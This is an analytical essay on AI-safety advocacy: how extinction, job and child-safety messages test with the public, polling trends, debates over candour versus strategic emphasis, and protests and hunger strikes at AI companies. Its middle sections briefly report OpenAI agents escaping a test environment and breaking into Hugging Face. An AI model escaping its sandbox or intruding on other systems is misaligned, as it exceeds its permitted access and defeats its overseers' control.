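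Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but people can find a message compelling without doing either. Their focus groups suggest this is true of messages about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared about their work but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely saw a political problem.

Each theme's average also depends on only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. People chose the other two as best about as often as worst. Different extinction messages might likewise have done better. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

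The researchers work in advocacy and campaigning at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction risk seriously and want laws to reduce it, so they had no obvious motive to make messages about it look weak. But they had already chosen jobs and children as promising themes from a survey that June, and they present the message test as validation.

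### Why might extinction rank so low?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death and respond to them defensively by holding their existing beliefs more tightly. They also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself seem unrealistic to them. Finally, they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to messages about AI.

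The explanation that people avoid the subject of death fits the results least well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve mass death, ranked above those about existential risk. The researchers attribute much of the interest in AI and children to news of teenagers who died by suicide. Fear needn't paralyse people, either. In a study of 418 people in Britain, those who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, while those who felt dread were less likely to, according to Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions*. If AI is similar, the kind of fear may matter more than whether a message is about death.

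The lack of any connection to experience is more plausible, because researchers have found that concrete examples help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more than those with statistics. Participants also found the victim stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference.

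*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the essay that favours leading with familiar concerns, credits Trippenbach and colleagues with another explanation that isn't in their paper. According to the essay, people need someone to rescue, and a story in which everyone dies gives them no role. This explanation is also untested.

A real incident may have some of what the extinction story lacks. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 whose members used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

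Before the second round, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story. Most participants had never heard it, many were horrified, and future catastrophes no longer seemed implausible to them. The script began with jobs, data centres and children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and finally to the possibility that AI itself could threaten humanity.

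This suggests that conservatives doubted the danger more than they refused to think about it. They also didn't need an argument designed around conservative values, the kind used in research on moral reframing. But focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and Engagious made two other changes between the rounds, either of which could have helped. In the second script, it acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI was making people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI was dehumanising.

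Participants in the first round supported all six policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who only want people to agree with those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

### From concern to a signature

In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website that raises money for projects, Social Change Lab planned experiments in Britain and the United States to compare how messages about different AI harms affect people's opinions, intentions, and actions such as signing a petition. It warned that messages that work in controlled settings might not work in a real campaign.

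The British trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that people were most willing to act after reading about AI's environmental harms, which scored 100 on an index. Jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The trial was randomised and registered in advance, so it is better evidence than a ranking of what people find compelling. However, the top harm scores exactly 100, so the index is probably scaled to the best performer. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, or show that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act than reading nothing. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but the essay gives no separate figure for those who read about extinction.

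Extinction ranked last in both tests, but the top theme differed. Jobs ranked first in the United States but well behind environmental harms in Britain. The US test, by Trippenbach and colleagues, had no environmental theme, and its runner-up, children, was not a separate harm in the British trial. Copying either ranking for a campaign in another country would be risky.

The essay also reports that a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, six times the turnout at PauseAI's London march that February. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because marching takes far more time than signing a petition.

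The largest experiment to measure action gives little reason to expect job warnings to mobilise people. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read nothing, and the rest read one of three statements about automation and AI from a fictional politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

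Among people who had read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while reading the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But none of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 points less willing.

Nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% of the sample signed when they got a link to it on the petition site Change.org. At most one in fourteen of those who said they would sign did. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The much higher rate in the British trial suggests that the way researchers offer a petition, and perhaps the year, can matter as much as what people have just read.

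People are also poor judges of which messages will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field test on 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions and pictures of local floods did better in the test. Best-worst scaling also relies on people's own judgement, so its rankings need to be checked against what people do. There appears to be no such field test of extinction messages yet.

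### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the extinction frame say it distracts from harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

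Extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An extinction message can therefore shift opinion even if it ranks last against other messages.

Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The one result in the critics' favour came from the second experiment, where those who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the large number of hypotheses, that result just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could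 easily have been due to chance. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction charge, that people who read about extinction immediately stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people in the survey could rate both dangers as high, whereas newspapers, legislatures and funders have to divide limited space, time and money between them. Silva's evidence that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at AI conferences is about this competition for resources, which a survey of the public can't measure. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of coverage. Hoes is careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

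### Falling behind China

Advocates of faster AI often argue that strict rules would let China win. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters whether they favoured stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead. Most did, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters had a similar result.

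That earlier survey also found majorities in favour of keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Voters want safety too, and tend to choose it when a pollster makes them pick. An advertisement wouldn't present the choice so evenly, and could describe the threat from China at length without mentioning what the rules were for. Change Research didn't test whether hearing the China message changes voters' minds, so its poll shows that the message starts at a disadvantage with them, but not that it fails. The poll also didn't cover officials, with whom Andreessen found the message useful.

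Fear of China can also lead people to want more regulation. In the Engagious focus groups, some conservative men worried that America would restrain itself while China did not, so most of them favoured a binding international agreement. In Britain, Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* found that messages about dependence on China polarised people, while messages about dependence on the United States motivated them.

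Promises of prosperity also meet public doubt. In February 2026, Change Research asked 1,741 voters how AI would affect their lives over the next five years. Seventy per cent expected their lives to be somewhat or very different, and among these, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% a change for the better. Engagious also tested a techno-optimistic script, and participants didn't believe its claims about health, food and the economy, or see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. However, Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules, so the industry might write a better script for its own side.

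### AI's use of energy

Messages about electricity can change people's beliefs about AI much more than their support for policies. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or one of four short texts. Two said that AI could save energy and help monitor the environment, and the other two stressed its heavy electricity use and emissions. Each argument came from a scientist in one text and a journalist in the other.

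On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative texts lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5.4 points, from an already favourable 42. The researchers had predicted the direction of this change and used a one-sided test, which gave a P-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would have given about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The positive texts raised belief by 21 points and lowered support for regulation by 4.2, though the change in support wasn't significant. It made little difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist.

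The negative texts also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. This is somewhat encouraging for safety groups that hope worries about data centres will spread to other dangers. But the only regulation in the experiment was environmental, so the result doesn't show that people who worry about electricity use will support limits on superintelligence.

### Did fear of extinction rise in 2026?

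On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. A senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Polls that month found widespread concern. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the same result as about two-thirds seeing at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

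These numbers are much higher than The Argument's figure of about a quarter from early summer, but they come from different questions, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a rise. Someone can be concerned about extinction, or see a moderate risk of it, while thinking it probably won't happen.

A question that pollsters repeat in the same words is a better guide. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, 43% were. Between 2023 and September 2026, this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

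Fear of extinction has therefore probably risen since 2023, almost entirely on the left, but it is unclear how much of the rise happened in 2026. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that technology would end the human race, about half the share who worried about its effects on privacy or misinformation. YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI, so the survey doesn't show how much fear of AI rose that year.

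Accounts of earlier trends conflict too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says Seismic's surveys found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite Seismic's 2025 survey, say this concern held steady at around 60%. At least one account must be comparing answers to different questions or from different populations.

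General pessimism about AI seems to have risen before the September warnings and then levelled off. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53%. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI, especially among young adults, had become less favorable that year after two years of improvement.

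The new gap between liberals and conservatives is a problem for groups that want support from both parties. The focus groups suggest that hearing about a real incident can make conservatives more worried, but most of those people had not heard of the Hugging Face incident until a researcher told them about it. If news of an incident mainly reaches people who are already worried, it could widen the gap.

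Even people who fear for human survival may not want what the more radical safety groups ask for. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But only 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that more people preferred slowing AI to stopping it, although most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

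## Should advocates lead with arguments that are not their main reason?

Messages about jobs and children ranked far above messages about extinction when Trippenbach and colleagues tested them. This gives advocates who mainly fear extinction a reason to talk about jobs and children instead. People in AI safety have argued since at least 2023 about whether doing so is honest and whether it works. Much of the argument is confused because "lying" and "being strategic" can each refer to several different acts.

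### Four things an advocate can do

Suppose a woman who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone testifies for a bill to protect children from chatbots. She believes chatbots are hurting children, but that isn't why she went into AI policy.

| Act | What she tells the committee | What the committee learns about her main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the order | She starts with children, then says she fears extinction even more | All of it, a few minutes late |
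| Staying silent | She talks only about children | Nothing |
| Understating when asked | A senator asks about extinction, and she calls it a remote possibility | That she has it only slightly, which is false |
| Denying | She says she doesn't believe AI could kill everyone | That she doesn't have it, which is false |

Advocates can easily defend choosing which argument to present first. Engagious planned its focus-group script to begin with present problems, hoping that the credibility earned on them would carry over to catastrophic ones. Denying their main reason would plainly be a lie, and most of the dispute is about whether advocates may leave it unmentioned.

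*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) attacks advocates' silence about their main concerns. A commenter on the essay describes a typical case, in which policy advocates argue for rules on advanced AI by saying it could help someone make a bioweapon, although they worry more about AI taking over. The commenter doesn't call this lying, because the bioweapon danger is real and people in politics leave out much of what they think. But the commenter would call it a lie if someone asked the advocates directly about a takeover and they implied the risk was lower than they believed.

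Leaving out a main reason also matters more when that reason explains what the speaker is asking for. Senators can judge a rule about children's chatbots without knowing what else the witness fears. If she also asks for a limit on the size of AI models, they need to know about her other fears, because harm to children doesn't explain the limit.

It can be hard to prove that someone is understating their view. At a Senate hearing, a senator asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He said he didn't know, then listed policies that would help either way, such as outside audits. One commenter on the essay thought this answer misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, while another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Both were guessing at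 his private opinion. Someone whose estimate ranges from 2% to 50% can honestly say he doesn't know, but he should give a senator any number he would give a friend.

### Does silence isolate the people who speak up?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour say many people in AI safety privately believe that a saner world would already have stopped work towards AGI, and that without a stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Instead of saying so, these people publicly support whatever seems feasible. In 2023 that was often responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

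According to Leahy and Alfour, when safety advocates kept quiet about wanting a halt, listeners thought the safety community was comfortable with further development and that only a small minority favoured stopping. Dario Amodei used scaling policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Alfour therefore hold that silence misleads the public and makes it harder for everyone else to be candid. They call silence lying whenever it predictably leads people to false beliefs, whatever the speaker intended.

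That definition is too broad. A commenter points out that if he doesn't mention his weekly iron supplement in a short conversation, people will wrongly assume he doesn't take one, but he hasn't lied to them. Silence is deceptive only if the listener could reasonably expect to be told. In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour complains that critics answered him with "Lies of omission are not lies!" But a legislator who asks an AI expert for advice can reasonably expect to hear about the danger the expert considers most important.

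Some of the people Leahy and Alfour accuse may also not hold the view they are supposed to be hiding. One commenter gave rough estimates of the chance of catastrophe under different policies:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| A presidential order pausing larger training runs in 2024 | 25% |
| A good American regulator that reviews safety arguments | 5% |
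| A strong international pause on all AI progress, including chips, for ten years or more | 3% |

Someone with these estimates could campaign for a regulator without hiding a preference for a simple pause, because they would expect the regulator to reduce the risk far more. They should still tell officials their 35% estimate. Advocates therefore have a stronger reason to be candid about the size of the danger than about the remedy, on which worried people honestly disagree.

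### Does plain speaking work better?

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that candour, which he distinguishes from rudeness and false certainty, is also more effective. In the comments, he says the test is whether the speaker has plainly named the key issue. Someone who fears superintelligence fails it by saying only that everyone can agree terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons.

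Soares believes officials respond to conviction, and that people who sound ashamed of a belief teach others to dismiss it. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and that five praised it strongly.

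Soares acknowledges that this evidence is limited. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and the members of Congress who had praised it privately were not yet willing to do so publicly. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023.

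Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's record fits Shlegeris's explanation better. In Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024), Lieu said that being scared of advanced models wasn't enough to legislate on, and that he needed to know what harm Congress would be preventing. By September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, he was again pressing for a bipartisan AI kill switch, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Lieu had heard warnings for years, and he seems to have needed an example. But Coxon's resignation was itself a blunt warning, so it is hard to separate the effect of events from the effect of candour.

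Some evidence from Britain suggests that politicians will at least listen to blunt advocates. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour says experts had told ControlAI that it couldn't talk to politicians about extinction or binding rules. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers on both, and 112 supported its campaign. A commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. He picked five of the 35 at random, searched for their statements on AI, and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. The campaign shows that many politicians will listen and sign, but not that they will spend political capital on the issue.

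Soares's next premise is that hedging hides how many experts are worried. He says advocates in Washington often act as if their view were fringe, although Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share it. In a survey of AI researchers described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the worry. A 5% risk is far from MIRI's view, so if every expert spoke candidly, officials would hear a wide range of estimates.

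Experts have since become more willing to speak out. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Finally, Soares argues that a policy sold on other grounds won't fit the real problem. His example is SB 1047, the California AI bill vetoed in 2024, whose drafters he had advised to say much more about extinction. By his account, the bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. He considers that a strange response to a danger that could kill everyone, and says listeners notice when a remedy doesn't match the stated fear. He cites J.D. Vance, who said regulation would entrench existing technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw only an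 ordinary industry trying to shut out competitors.

Shlegeris thinks a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and that the actual bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Soares recalls telling the drafters that a stronger bill was less likely to pass but would do more for public understanding, though he admits hindsight may colour his memory. They disagree mainly about whether to give up a modest law now for a better debate later. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill adds that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

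### The case for selective emphasis

Audiences have different concerns, and an advocate testifying as a witness may have only five minutes to address them. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, while some liberals worried that companies would ignore new rules. An advocate who discusses export controls with the conservatives and enforcement with the liberals tells neither group anything false. But the groups may later compare what they heard, so she should be comfortable with each knowing what she told the other.

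Defenders of selective emphasis also say that the lesser concerns are real and sincerely held. That is often true, but outsiders can't tell how sincerely they are held. Before it concentrated on extinction, ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people). Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused it of exaggerating the harm with cherry-picked statistics and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and challenged Habryka to show which passages overstated the problem. He says ControlAI began with short campaigns partly to get its funding started. That is slightly awkward for him because he co-wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, although he says those campaigns also discussed extinction.

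The narrow coalitions that Leicht prefers could include artists who care about copyright. PauseAI tried something similar with little success. In a comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, someone who spent about a year at PauseAI says they expected people who joined for other reasons to start caring about extinction risk, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. The commenter now thinks extinction should be prominent in everything PauseAI does, even a protest about a company's broken promise.

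One failed appeal on Facebook is weak evidence, and Leicht wants artists to lead such groups rather than join someone else's. A successful appeal can also cause trouble. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complains that factions with smaller concerns took over the name "AI safety", which people worried about extinction had first used for themselves.

The most practical argument for restraint is that early extreme claims can reduce access to policymakers, both for the advocates who make them and for others. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay who had interviewed policy staff for a grant evaluation describes how this happens. Inexperienced advocates get a meeting with congressional staff and propose something with no chance of passing. The staff are polite and laugh about it afterwards. Six months later an experienced group brings a similar proposal and finds that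 the staff have already dismissed the idea.

The amateurs in this story fail partly because they don't understand Congress, which is a separate problem from their candour. Soares suggests that advocates can tell a senator what they believe, offer to explain why, and propose working together where their interests overlap. He also warns that an official who has heard only about bioweapons may lose patience when the same advocate returns a year later to say that everyone could die. The witness at the child-safety hearing could avoid both problems by starting with children and adding one plain sentence about extinction.

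### When opponents publish the research or the money

OpenAI provides the clearest industry case. In January 2026, it and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced a California ballot measure on children and chatbots. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous legislative session. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety organisations to endorse its proposals. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the effort, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, but the coalition reportedly left the company's role out of its outreach.

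In April the San Francisco Standard revealed that several people involved in the coalition hadn't known who was paying for it. The leader of one nonprofit told the newspaper it gave her "a very grimy feeling", and Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeated the remark. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), an official California filing from January, did disclose the funding, listing the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". Elsewhere the funding was omitted rather than denied, but organisations still lent their names without knowing whom they were helping. For that reason, failing to disclose who is behind a message can do more damage than failing to disclose one of several motives. The policy also suited its sponsor. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and others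 had asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, which they said offered children too little and limited families' right to sue.

OpenAI had earlier demanded documents from small advocacy groups because it suspected they had hidden backers. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary on the need to expose conflicts of interest. The California filing lists O'Leary as the company's contact.

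Publicity about the safety side's message research has come mostly from its opponents. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety campaigns, drew attention to surveys by the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. According to Ben's Bites' summary of her account, the surveys found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In spring 2026, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng cited a British group's message tests in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He told readers to expect a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment, because the tests had found that arguments about extinction didn't persuade people.

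Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. This objection is partly unfair, because testing which true argument people understand best doesn't make the argument insincere, and Ng agrees that jobs and children deserve serious attention. But it is stronger against a group that has never mentioned its main fear. Publishing the tests alongside the main reason would let a group say it had nothing to hide. Leading the Future would find that harder to say, because its advertisements often left out AI altogether.

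Opponents can also mislead people about funding. The New York Post publicised a report in which the Bull Moose Project said a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's presentation deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds causes such as farm animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of how much goes to AI campaigns. If safety groups publish their own figures, reporters can at least check such claims against them.

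Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these revelations changed public opinion. They are known to have hurt OpenAI's relations with groups whose support it wanted, and their main effect on the safety groups was to give critics another argument.

### Is PauseAI careless with facts?

A group can be completely open about its aims and still make inaccurate claims. Some people who want AI development to slow down refuse to support PauseAI because, they say, its page on AI's risks lists everything bad anyone has said about the technology, including exaggerated claims. In their view, this damages the credibility a pause would need.

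They also object to its proposed limits. PauseAI has suggested requiring approval to train models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small enough for a hobbyist to train. It has also proposed banning models likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, unless their developers can guarantee safety. Many models already score higher and have not caused a catastrophe.

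Defenders reply that the website is probably out of date, and that the intention was to allow existing AI and regulate anything stronger. They see the long list of risks as a way to lead newcomers from familiar dangers to extinction, not as carelessness about the truth. One supporter adds that there is no sign in research on protest that a few hard-to-defend claims on a website make a movement backfire. A critic answers that some people avoid such claims because they care about the truth, whether or not the claims do harm.

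The defence answers the criticism of the limits better than the charge of exaggeration. PauseAI can replace an old threshold that technology has made outdated. Whether the list of risks is exaggerated depends on each claim in it, and a good reason for including a subject doesn't make a particular claim about it true.

Advocates of candour face the same problem. Soares wrote that almost nobody who had studied AI thought the danger was really small, and commenters named an informed sceptic who had put the risk at about 1%. Soares replied that he had said "most anyone", not everyone. An advocate can bluntly warn that AI may kill everyone, give her own estimate, and still admit that some experts think the risk is tiny.

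## Do protest and civil disobedience help moderate AI safety groups?

Since early 2025, people who fear advanced AI have blocked office doors, gone on hunger strike and marched through London. None of the companies they targeted has stopped developing its models. Nobody appears to have measured whether these actions helped or hurt the groups that use only lobbying and legal protest, so any answer has to rely on turnout, headlines, a few remarks by politicians and research on other movements.

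### The record so far

| Date | Action | People | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stop AI blocks OpenAI's doors in San Francisco | Three arrests | A permanent ban on superintelligence | At least one jail sentence |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes, including at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Three | Stop developing frontier AI, or promise to if rivals do | Press coverage, no reply from the two companies |
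| 19 November 2026 | Rally and blockade at Anthropic in San Francisco | Over 100, about four arrests | A ban on AI that builds its own successor | Press coverage, mostly of the arrests |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally in London | About 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI | PauseAI's largest rally |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike at Anthropic | One, with others joining briefly | Any one of eight conditions | Still going on 2 December |

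Police arrested three people for the 2025 blockade, including Reichstadter. Late that year, according to Transformer, someone from San Francisco's public defender's office jumped on stage at an event to serve Altman with a subpoena for the protesters' trial. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported in August that Wynd Kaufmyn was about to serve 14 days in jail. Stop AI had hoped to use a necessity defense. If Kaufmyn used one, it failed.

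Reichstadter also began the 2025 hunger strikes, asking Anthropic's Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, then fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he made a much milder demand. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do so. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd lists coverage in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, but says neither company responded.

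Protest picked up again in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes campaigners gathering at Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher warned about extinction. The figure of 1,000 people for PauseAI's November rally comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, and is uncertain because organisers tend to overestimate their own crowds. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people to Downing Street to demand state controls on AI and data centres.

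### Eight ways to end a hunger strike

*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November. He opposes recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system gets better at making the next. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists his eight conditions, any one of which would end the hunger strike.

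Anthropic could meet two of them. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt all its AI work and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two more, by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development or by using executive powers in California or Washington to stop recursive self-improvement within the country.

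Callender's other four conditions for stopping aren't really demands. He would stop if his health fell below limits he has set, if he found a better use of his time, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.

The warning label is the only condition that seems remotely likely to produce a concession. Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market prospectus that AI could end humanity. The label would repeat that statement, but to customers, who are less likely to read a prospectus, while rivals kept selling products without a label. Callender plans to make the same demand of OpenAI next.

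### PauseAI's case for a movement

In mid-2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and his colleague Matilda da Rui argued for a mass movement. They imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes it. She still does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a growing industry and none of her voters has mentioned the subject. They argue that six months of messages from constituents might move her to act when another briefing wouldn't. They say something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels that February, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

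Protest has a limited role in this plan. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a movement needed citizens who accept the cause, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. They see PauseAI as an organiser. Its marches are meant to show politicians how many people care and how seriously, so frightening ordinary people away would defeat the purpose.

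They also argue that a movement has to exist before a crisis, because public attention fades quickly. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave them a chance to act on this. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes told people in AI safety to spend the next few days contacting journalists and policymakers, attending protests and speaking out online.

PauseAI had done all its work since 2023 on less than $600,000, with groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 people a month applying to volunteer. FLI spent almost ten times as much on marketing in 2025 alone. Da Rui and Fournes reasonably conclude that nobody has yet tried the strategy with substantial funding, though this doesn't show that more funding would make it work.

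Da Rui and Fournes claimed that policymakers won't act without a constituency. Critics pointed to a one-off executive ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which had no public movement behind it. Fournes conceded that the claim was too strong. He now argues only that a lasting international pause needs a constituency, because one executive can reverse another's decision overnight. Da Rui and Fournes also note that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without much of a constituency, but they think the commercial and military incentives to continue are far stronger in AI.

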